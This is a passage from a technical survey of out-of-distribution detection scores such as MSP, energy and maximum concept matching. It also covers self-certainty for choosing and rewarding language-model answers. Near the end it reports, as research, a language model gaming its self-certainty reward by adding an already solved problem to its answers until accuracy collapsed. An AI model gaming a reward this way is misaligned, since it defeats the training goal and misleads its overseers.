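OpenOOD v1.5 did not test H(U;p), Shannon entropy or GEN. But the training recipe for the three smaller datasets makes energy and H(U;p) nearly equivalent, so the energy column is a good estimate of what H(U;p) would have scored. By that estimate, H(U;p) would beat MSP by 0.5 to 2.0 points on far-OOD data and would be between 0.8 points worse and 0.6 points better on near-OOD data. The same probably applies to the ImageNet network, since SGD with weight decay is the usual recipe for a ResNet-50.

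Temperature scaling improved MSP in all eight rows. Scaled MSP matched or beat the energy score on all four near-OOD datasets but did worse on all four far-OOD datasets. Users who want to keep MSP can therefore improve it slightly with a calibration step that may be useful anyway.

KL matching was the weakest of these scores on both CIFAR datasets but did better than MSP on ImageNet, the setting that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues designed it for. Its average AUROC on near-OOD data for ImageNet was slightly higher than MaxLogit's (76.6% against 76.5%). *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports the same averages, and in its results KL matching had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit on NINCO, one of the two near-OOD sets, but a worse FPR95 on both.

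Methods that also use the network's features reached higher AUROCs, but not reliably. On ImageNet, ASH, which prunes and rescales the features before computing the logits, had the best far-OOD result, at 95.7%, and scored 78.2% on near-OOD data. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, ASH scored only 75.3%, well below MSP, and GradNorm scored 54.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best across all the datasets.

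### Newer benchmarks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 extend these comparisons to other networks, training methods and kinds of data. They test MSP and usually entropy or energy, but again none of them tests H(U;p) as a score.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on four ID datasets under three training methods. It divided the OOD data into near, mid and far by distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It ranked the scores within each setting rather than comparing averages, and identified the groups that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

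Whether MSP or another score works better depends partly on the network. In the study, scores based on the margins between classes did best on near-OOD data for convolutional networks, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the data got farther from the ID data. For fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how well a low-dimensional model of the ID features could reconstruct the input's features. Measuring how tightly the features of each class clustered also made it possible to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network without any OOD data.

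In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) varied the training loss instead. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses, using OpenOOD's datasets. The usual cross-entropy loss gave the most consistent AUROCs on near-OOD and far-OOD data. For this loss, they used validation data to choose between MSP and entropy as the score. For a loss that produces no class probabilities, they used the distance to the nearest training image. They stress that their results compare pairs of losses and scores, not the scores alone.

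*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both MSP and entropy for the same CIFAR-10 networks, trained in six ways. Entropy had the higher AUROC every time, by 0.15 to 0.24 points on near-OOD data (CIFAR-100) and by 0.24 to 0.54 points on far-OOD data (SVHN). The training method mattered much more on far-OOD data, where the AUROC of entropy ranged from 87.6% to 94.9%.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* shows that changing the score can do little when the network's outputs are uninformative. It fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to recognise five conditions of apple leaves, then tested it with flowers as near-OOD data and textures and cars as far-OOD data. It uses H(U;p) only as the training loss for Outlier Exposure (OE). The table gives AUROCs.

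| Training and score | Flowers (near) | Textures (far) | Cars (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 41.5% | 77.5% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, energy | 40.4% | 77.7% | 51.6% |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 79.4% | 84.4% | 75.1% |
| OE, MSP | 82.6% | 93.3% | 87.3% |
| Energy training, energy | 95.2% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Both scores did worse than chance on flowers, and replacing MSP with energy made little difference anywhere. Changing the training helped far more, even when it included no outliers. The network in the third row has a separate yes/no output for each class instead of a softmax, so all five outputs can be "no".

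The newest benchmarks still don't include H(U;p). *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tests MSP, MaxLogit, entropy and energy on its dataset for finding unknown objects in laser scans of roads.

### Detecting OOD inputs or detecting errors?

A score can be better than MSP at detecting OOD inputs and worse at detecting the classifier's own mistakes. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, a prediction with an MSP of m is correct with probability m, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other score can separate correct from wrong predictions better than MSP. For detecting OOD inputs, however, it can help to ignore ambiguity between known classes.

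Many systems need to reject both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and misclassified in-distribution (ID) ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) studies this combined task. Confusing an OOD input with a misclassified ID one does no harm here, since the system should reject both, but confusing a correct prediction with an incorrect one does.

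Invented logits for three images show why the standard scores struggle:

| Input | Logits | MSP | H(U;p) | Energy | Chance that the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID image | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.993 | 4.51 | 6.01 | 99% |
| Ambiguous ID image | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 5.19 | 9.69 | 50% |
| OOD image | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.948 | 3.05 | 4.05 | 0% |

The rows are in the best order for the combined task. MSP wrongly ranks the OOD image above the ambiguous one. H(U;p) and energy correctly rank the OOD image last, but they rank the ambiguous image above the clear one.

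The ideal score for the combined task is the probability that an input is in-distribution, multiplied by the probability that the prediction is correct given that the input is in-distribution. MSP estimates the second factor, so adding information about the first makes more sense than replacing MSP. Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC, similarly combines a softmax score with other information that helps identify OOD inputs. Across many ImageNet-scale datasets and several convolutional networks, SIRC consistently matched or beat the baseline on the combined task, while existing OOD detection methods did not.

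*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues more broadly that scores should be judged on all the failures a system will meet, because most applications will also face changes that cause errors but leave the correct label the same, such as a different camera. In OpenOOD v1.5, for example, Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled images of known classes to the ID test data for ImageNet, and MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The classifier's accuracy on the ID data also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so many of the ID images that MSP flagged were probably misclassified. Flagging those would be useful in practice, even though the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

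Newer studies mostly support MSP for detecting errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports a result in favour of simple probability-based scores and cites a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure.

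## When do both scores fail?

MSP and H(U;p) both treat an output far from uniform as a sign that the input is familiar. Both can therefore fail when a classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input or unsure about a familiar one. Research has traced these failures to inputs far from the training data, to ambiguity, and to training sets so narrow that the network stops using features that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

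### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a classifier separates two species of fish by a single measurement x. Typical values are 1 for one species and −1 for the other, and their logits are x and −x.

| x | MSP | H(U;p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 10.00 |

A value of 10 is far outside the training data and probably comes from a faulty sensor, but it gets the highest scores in the table. As x grows, MSP approaches 1 and H(U;p) grows without limit.

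Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, the common kind that replace negative values by zero between layers. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, the point αx therefore crosses only finitely many borders and then stays in one region for good. There the logits are

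z_k = α (v_k·x) + a_k

where the weights v_k and constants a_k belong to that region. Unless two classes tie for the largest v_k·x, which almost never happens if their weights differ, the gaps between the top logit and the others grow in proportion to α. MSP then tends to 1, and apart from a bounded remainder,

H(U;p) ≈ α (max_k v_k·x − mean_k v_k·x)

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only slows this growth. The energy score, LSE(z), avoids it only if all the logits fall as α grows. Hein and colleagues also show that a network whose logits approach zero far from every training point returns a nearly uniform output there, so the softmax is not the only cause of the failure.

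They tested the construction by scaling up images of random noise until MSP reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. These factors push many pixel values above the allowed maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images. But when they clipped the values back to the allowed range, at least 98.7% of the images for each dataset still had an MSP above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with a few specks of colour.

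Pearce and colleagues reply that scaling is the obvious way to make an outlier in one or two dimensions, but not in images, text or audio, which have bounded ranges. They also doubt that a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD. The theorem seems most relevant to inputs without a natural limit, such as laboratory measurements, though the nearly white pictures show that it has some relevance to images too.

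### The same output for an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks returns (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for a photograph of a cat and a dog on a sofa, and the same probabilities for a photograph of a fox. Both images have an MSP of 0.50 and an H(U;p) of 2.00. Entropy, KL matching and every other function of p also score them equally, so a detector using any of these scores either flags both or accepts both. A score that depends on the overall level of the logits might separate them, but not if the network computes the same features for both.

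Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem has no simple fix, because the outputs of classifiers trained only on known classes measure uncertainty about which of those classes is correct, whereas detection requires determining whether the input comes from another distribution.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests both cases in which a model's uncertainty doesn't match how unfamiliar an input is. For familiar but ambiguous inputs, it uses ImageNet images that human annotators gave more than one label. Scores based on uncertainty separated these from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. For unfamiliar inputs with confident predictions, it uses photographs of striped textures, on which all the logit-based scores did about as well as chance. In a smaller experiment, a network trained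 to tell cars from trucks was as confident on clear pictures of dogs as it was on trucks.

Across 14 image models and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when it accepted 95% of ID images. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, MSP accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions. The caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, and the classifier may well have labelled many of the pairs correctly, so this high acceptance rate is less serious than it looks.

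Averaging over many plausible networks doesn't solve the problem in principle, because their predictions become more similar as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting OOD inputs with more training data, approaching the performance of a single network.

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector can be useful without answering the right question, as long as its answer usually matches the answer to that question. Their argument shows that the two answers aren't guaranteed to agree, but it doesn't establish how often they differ. Their ambiguous images are also a deliberately hard subset of the ID data.

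Whether flagging an ambiguous image is a mistake depends on the detector's purpose, as does the choice between the two scores. The objection matters most when the system must treat ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs differently, for example by collecting new training data only for unknown diseases. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) describes a field divided between detecting new classes and detecting failures. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the usual OOD evaluation implicitly assumes that the classifier labels every accepted ID input correctly. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) calls the difficulty of separating misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs an overlooked limitation of existing methods.

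Some measured failures also come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included one of the training classes in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the argument about the wrong question, since a cleaner benchmark would not fix the failure on the fox.

### How much does each cause contribute?

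Pearce and colleagues note that softmax confidence typically reaches AUROCs between 75% and 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only one to five points. They argue that softmax confidence often works because OOD inputs tend to produce weaker features in less familiar combinations.

Comparing MSP and entropy with a density estimate of the features can help explain their errors. MSP and entropy detect an OOD input only if its features lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of most ID inputs. A density estimate only requires the features to lie outside the clusters formed by the training data. If the density estimate detects an input that entropy misses, the features contained information that the softmax score did not use. If both miss the input, its features probably overlap with those of ID inputs.

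Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. The table gives AUROCs.

| ID data | MSP | Entropy | Density of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% |
| SVHN | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Mean | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% |

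On average, the density estimate gained 4.2 points over entropy, which the paper attributes to ambiguous ID inputs and to OOD inputs that the softmax places in confident regions. It attributes the other 7.4 points to overlapping features. (For CIFAR-10, the paper prints an overlap of 0.7 points, but 100 − 89.3 is 10.7, which also fits the mean.) On CIFAR-100, the gain was 2.0 points and the overlap was 17.5, so even a perfect use of the output would leave most of the problem unsolved. The overlap figures may be too high because they include any error in the density estimate.

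Pretraining removed most of the overlap. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on each of five datasets (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans), again using the other four as OOD data. The mean AUROC was 99.0% for MSP and 100.0% for the density estimate.

They chose datasets with little ambiguity and OOD data unrelated to the training classes, and they say that softmax confidence may do worse elsewhere. Their results are good evidence against the claim that MSP works only by luck, but don't refute the experiment with ambiguous ImageNet images, which tests the condition they left out.

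### Classifiers trained on one narrow domain

A classifier of colon tissue is trained only on microscope images. Features that distinguish microscope images from photographs don't help it tell tissue types apart, so the classification loss doesn't reward the network for keeping them. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that this is why detectors built on such classifiers can miss inputs that a person would easily recognize as foreign.

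Their theorem describes a representation z of an input x that minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here y is the class and I is mutual information, the average reduction in the entropy of one variable from learning the other. The first term penalises all information in z about the input, and the second rewards information in z about the class. Suppose x consists of class features and domain features that are independent of each other, and all the training data come from one domain. Removing the domain features from z then lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the optimal z contains no information about the domain.

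Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise this objective, so the theorem needs experimental support. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on eleven narrow datasets, including satellite images, food and playing cards. They held out a third of the classes as OOD data from the same domain, and took other OOD data from eight unrelated datasets. The table gives FPR95 with OOD as the positive class. The averages omit a dataset of rocks, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

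| Score | Colon: new tissue types | Colon: other domains | Ten datasets: new classes | Ten datasets: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.1% | 53.0% | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 70.7% | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, same network | 40.8% | 12.5% | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen pretrained network | 67.4% | 0.0% | 79.7% | 0.9% |

For the colon classifier, MSP had a false positive rate of 3.3% on chest X-rays, 38.2% on handwritten digits and 96.1% on textures. The 53% that the abstract gives for the digits is actually the average over all eight datasets. Neither this study nor its successor tested H(U;p). The energy score, which often ranks inputs in almost the same order as H(U;p), was no better than MSP on average.

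The Mahalanobis distance result in the third row of the table weakens the claim that the features collapse. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, relative to their usual spread. For colon tissue, its false positive rate on other domains was less than a quarter of MSP's, although both scores used the same fine-tuned network. Much of the missing information must therefore still have been in the features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information directly.

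*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, offers an explanation that fits these results better. In six of eight narrow datasets, the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 varied in about as many independent directions as there were classes, out of a possible 2,048. OOD inputs usually differed more than ID inputs in the remaining directions, but those directions have little effect on the last layer's output. The paper proves that if OOD features match ID features in the main directions, and the last layer is insensitive to the others, then MSP scores must have close distributions for ID and OOD inputs, and so must energy scores.

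The same bound applies to H(U;p). The proof for the energy score requires only that the score never change by more than the logits do. H(U;p) meets this requirement because its gradient with respect to the logits, which has entries p_k − 1/K, always has length below 1.

To restore the lost sensitivity, the 2026 paper uses a "teacher", a frozen network called DINOv2 that was trained on a wide range of images. Yang and colleagues take the teacher's features and remove the directions that separate the class averages. They train the classifier to predict what remains alongside its usual task, then discard the teacher. The table gives the average FPR95 over eight datasets for a ResNet-50, again with OOD as the positive class.

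| Score | Other domains: ordinary | Other domains: with teacher | New classes: ordinary | New classes: with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |

The teacher helped all three scores, but MSP after the special training was still far worse on other domains than Mahalanobis distance after ordinary training. With the teacher's own features at test time, the rate fell to 1.1% on other domains but was 81.2% on new classes. For a narrow classifier, it therefore makes sense to use a separate pretrained network to reject inputs from other domains and the classifier itself to look for new classes. When the 2025 paper tested this arrangement with nearest neighbours as the second stage, the average rate was 2.5% on other domains but still 64.3% on new classes.

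These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect results Pearce and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on satellite and cancer images. The different OOD datasets may explain part of the gap. The amount of fine-tuning may also contribute, since the ResNet-50 networks in the 2025 study were fine-tuned for 300 epochs. The 2026 paper reports that a fine-tuned network's features vary in fewer directions as training continues, while the false positive rate tends to rise.

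### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about the simple scores in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and tested whether the classifiers could detect images from the other classes. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for unknown ones across the standard benchmarks and three training methods, including the ordinary method with MSP. Among ImageNet classifiers of many designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

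They then improved the classifier with longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot training targets with slightly softer ones. MSP reached an AUROC of 82.7% on Tiny ImageNet with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, up from 57.7% in earlier work, and 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with six known classes, up from 67.7%. When they gave the best existing method the same improvements, its average AUROC was almost identical to that of MaxLogit. Much of the apparent progress over MSP had therefore come from better training.

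Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are also better calibrated, so low confidence becomes a better sign of a new class. This explains why confidence should track errors on known classes, but calibration on ID data doesn't constrain the output for a new class, such as a fox. The explanation based on features seems stronger, since a network that distinguishes known classes by more detailed features has more features whose absence can affect its output.

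The link between accuracy and OOD detection also weakens among the most accurate classifiers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detectors. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original training recipe, and −0.08 above it. In the lower range, AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for MSP and GEN. However, many of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and shrinks the gaps between logits, so accuracy itself may not be the cause. Some modern recipes that train on blends of images narrow the range of the top logit, which increases the overlap between ID and OOD scores.

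In their extended paper, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for MSP in 54 models of varied design. The AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy at first, then varied much more once accuracy passed about 75%. The largest jump came from models pretrained on a collection that included the OOD classes. So better training is a sensible first step for a weak classifier, but accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between strong ones.

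### Which failures can outlier training reduce?

Training on outliers reduces confidence on inputs that resemble them. Hein and colleagues trained networks to lower their largest log-probability on noise images. One version used the noise images unchanged, and the other first altered each one to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

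| OOD data | Ordinary training | Noise | Altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The training eliminated the failures on noise and greatly reduced those on house numbers, without increasing the classification error. It did not help on CIFAR-100, whose images share structure with the training data. The theorem about scaling still holds after this training because it applies to any ReLU network. With altered noise, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

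In principle, Outlier Exposure can also help H(U;p) separate ambiguous ID inputs from outliers, as in the earlier cat-or-dog example. It cannot help either score when an ID input carries no information about its class, like the common side of a euro coin, or when an unfamiliar input has the features of a known class.

Li and colleagues give another example of how the choice of outliers limits detection. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra outlier class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

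Neither study of narrow domains tested Outlier Exposure, but in principle it removes the cause of failure they identify. Once the training data include photographs as outliers, learning features that distinguish microscope images from photographs lowers the loss. The apple-leaf experiment in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* supports this, since Outlier Exposure made MSP much better at detecting cars. But photographs of cars would not help a colon classifier recognise a new type of tissue. That would require outliers from the same kind of microscope, similar enough to the new tissue for the network to learn the relevant features.

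## How are the two scores used with vision-language and large language models?

MSP and H(U;p) need only a set of logits, so they also work with models that have no fixed list of classes. Researchers have adapted MSP to detect OOD images with vision-language models. With language models, they have instead used KL(U‖p) to choose among a model's answers and to train the model.

### Maximum concept matching

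CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify an image, we write a prompt such as "this is a photo of a husky" for each class and compute the cosine similarity s_k between the image's vector and the vector of prompt k. We can switch to a new set of classes by changing only the class names in the prompts.

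Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM):

MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

With CLIP, MSP uses the similarities between an image and a list of class names as the logits, and τ as the temperature. An image is "OOD" here if its class is not on the list, so CLIP may have seen many similar images in training.

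The temperature matters because the similarities lie close together. Here are two invented images, with the class names husky, malamute, tabby cat and truck:

| Image | Similarities | Largest similarity | MCM at τ = 0.01 | MCM at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (ID) | 0.280, 0.275, 0.160, 0.140 | 0.280 | 0.622 | 0.2666 |
| Unfamiliar image (OOD) | 0.290, 0.260, 0.250, 0.240 | 0.290 | 0.930 | 0.2576 |

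The largest similarity ranks the unfamiliar image above the husky, because the unfamiliar image matches every name fairly well. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 multiplies their differences by 100, and the husky then gets a low score because its two best matches are nearly tied. At τ = 1, the husky correctly scores higher, although both scores are barely above 1/4.

A temperature of τ = 1 is already high for similarities that differ by only about 0.1, so MCM ranks images almost exactly by the largest similarity minus the mean. This difference is 0.066 for the husky and 0.030 for the other image. The high temperature also explains why Ming and colleagues saw little change when they raised τ to 10. At τ = 1, H(U;p) would rank the images by the variance of their similarities, which also puts the husky first.

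Unlike the mean logit of an ordinary classifier, CLIP's mean similarity can vary a lot between images because the user chooses the class names after training. Subtracting this mean removes differences between images that are unrelated to any particular class.

Ming and colleagues also prove that, if an OOD image is about equally similar to all the names, MCM's false positive rate is no higher than that of the largest similarity alone once τ exceeds a certain value. They estimate this value at 0.65 for one pair of datasets, below the τ = 1 they use. But the estimate is sensitive to the detection threshold, which is rounded to 0.011. With a threshold of 0.0106, their formula would give 1.05, above the τ they use.

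The measured benefit is better evidence. The table shows averages over four OOD datasets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), and in-distribution (ID) is the positive class. ImageNet-20 is a set of 20 ImageNet classes.

| ID data | AUROC: largest similarity | AUROC: MCM | FPR95: largest similarity | FPR95: MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-20 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 13.9% | 2.6% |
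| ImageNet | 83.6% | 90.8% | 69.1% | 42.7% |

The softmax made no difference for cars, which are easy to tell from plants and scenery, but it helped a great deal on ImageNet.

Ming and colleagues trained a new last layer on CLIP's image features and tested two scores on the resulting ImageNet classifier. The energy score had an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 90.8% for MCM and 82.0% for MSP. The energy result is an exception to their claim that MCM outperforms methods that require training.

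Training can also teach a classifier the wrong cues. In a test with water birds and land birds, the OOD images showed the birds' usual backgrounds without any birds. The FPR95 was 39.6% for MSP on the trained classifier and 5.9% for MCM, probably because the classifier had learned to rely on the background.

### MCM on harder data

MCM's original ImageNet results came mostly from OOD images that look very different from the ID classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from October 2025, tested the same version of CLIP on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, which are harder. The table gives averages over these three datasets. MaxLogit here is essentially the largest similarity, and LogitGap averages over the top fifth of the classes.

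| Score | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: FPR95 | 100 ImageNet classes: AUROC | 100 ImageNet classes: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 74.8% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 52.5% |
| MaxLogit | 77.0% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 46.7% |
| MCM | 77.2% | 78.8% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| LogitGap | 79.2% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 44.2% |

MCM's AUROC on ImageNet was nearly 14 points lower than in the 2022 tests, and its advantage over the largest similarity had almost disappeared. Its FPR95 was slightly worse.

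LogitGap did better than MCM on both ID datasets. If MCM used its usual τ = 1, it would have ranked images almost the same way LogitGap does when averaging over all the classes, so the gain would have come mainly from leaving out the class names least similar to the image. LogitGap also did worse when it included too many classes.

Results for MCM also vary between papers. With ImageNet-20 as ID and ten related classes as OOD, Ming and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 12.9%, while the 2025 study reported 22.6%.

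### Self-certainty: choosing among answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score an answer by averaging KL(U‖p) over its n tokens:

Self-certainty = (1/n) Σ_i KL(U‖p_i) = (1/n) Σ_i H(U;p_i) − log V

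Here p_i is the output at step i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Averaging H(U;p) instead would give the same ranking.

The purpose is to pick the best of several sampled answers to the same question. This is answer selection rather than OOD detection, because the score only has to rank answers to one question. It doesn't have to separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and all the questions may be familiar.

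Kang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to sample 64 answers to each question in a mathematics benchmark. They compared self-certainty with entropy, perplexity (which depends only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens) and the sum of squared probabilities. Self-certainty kept improving as the number of answers rose to 32 and 64, while the other measures levelled off or got worse after 16.

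One reason may be that the other measures tended to favour longer answers, while self-certainty was almost unrelated to length. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model was repeating itself. The comparison did not include MSP. The closest measure it included was perplexity, which would equal the exponential of the average −log MSP if the model always chose its most likely token.

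However, choosing by self-certainty was less accurate than taking the most common answer. The table gives the accuracy of four ways of choosing an answer, with 32 samples for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others.

| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | CRUXEval (predicting program output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.7% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
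| Highest self-certainty | 22.0% | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| Most common answer | 26.3% | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 26.7% | 91.0% | 64.1% | 50.9% |

The weighted vote gives the answer with rank r among N a weight of (N − r + 1)^1.2. It improved on the ordinary vote by at most 0.7 points, so self-certainty added little when answers could be counted. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where every sample may be different, leaving no repeated answers to count. There it beat the usual method of always taking the most likely next token, for both models tested.

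### What a large vocabulary does to the score

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, cross-entropy to the uniform distribution gives each token a weight of 1/100,000, however likely it is. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9, ten alternatives share almost all the rest, and every other token has a probability of 10⁻¹². The KL divergence from uniform is then 16.1, and the eleven plausible tokens contribute only about 0.0005 to the cross-entropy. If the probability of each unlikely token falls to 10⁻¹³, the KL divergence rises to 18.4, although the text that the model would write hardly changes.

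The top token still affects the score indirectly. If its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and all the others shrink in proportion, each of the others becomes 50 times less likely, which adds about 3.9 to the score.

Differences between answers can be small on this scale. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a correct answer to a shopping problem scored 17.81 and an incorrect one 17.13. The difference of 0.68 means the geometric mean of all the token probabilities was about half as large for the correct answer.

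The unlikely tokens may contribute more than noise to H(U;p). They affect it mainly through the mean logit, where unrelated errors in 100,000 logits largely cancel, but a change to all the logits together, such as multiplying them by a constant, does not.

Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform distribution with the token frequencies in answers to the MATH training questions, which gives rare tokens less weight. With 64 samples, accuracy on MATH rose from 56.5% to 56.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.6% to 86.4%. This was a single trial, but it suggests that giving rare tokens less weight does not reliably improve accuracy.

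### Self-certainty as a training reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty to train language models without any correct answers. Their method, Intuitor, samples a group of answers to each question and computes the self-certainty u_i of each. It then converts these scores into relative rewards:

A_i = (u_i − mean(u)) / std(u)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

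The table compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matches the correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matches the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

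Self-certainty came close to the other rewards on mathematics and did better on code, although the model had trained only on mathematics.

How the training uses the score also matters. When Zhao and colleagues maximised self-certainty directly, by following its gradient, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A model trained this way can raise the score by making unlikely tokens even less likely. They also tried scoring the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to get higher scores by adding an already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their experiment.

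### Do the gains last?

Those main results came after only 58 training steps. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Much of the early gain came from models following instructions better, such as by giving the answer in the right format. Models that already followed instructions well gained little.

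In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that can be computed without correct answers. Self-certainty and agreement with the most common answer degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed during one pass through the data. Rewards based on entropy led to repetitive text, and one based on the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that all such rewards strengthen the preferences a model already has, which helps only when the model's confidence matches correctness.

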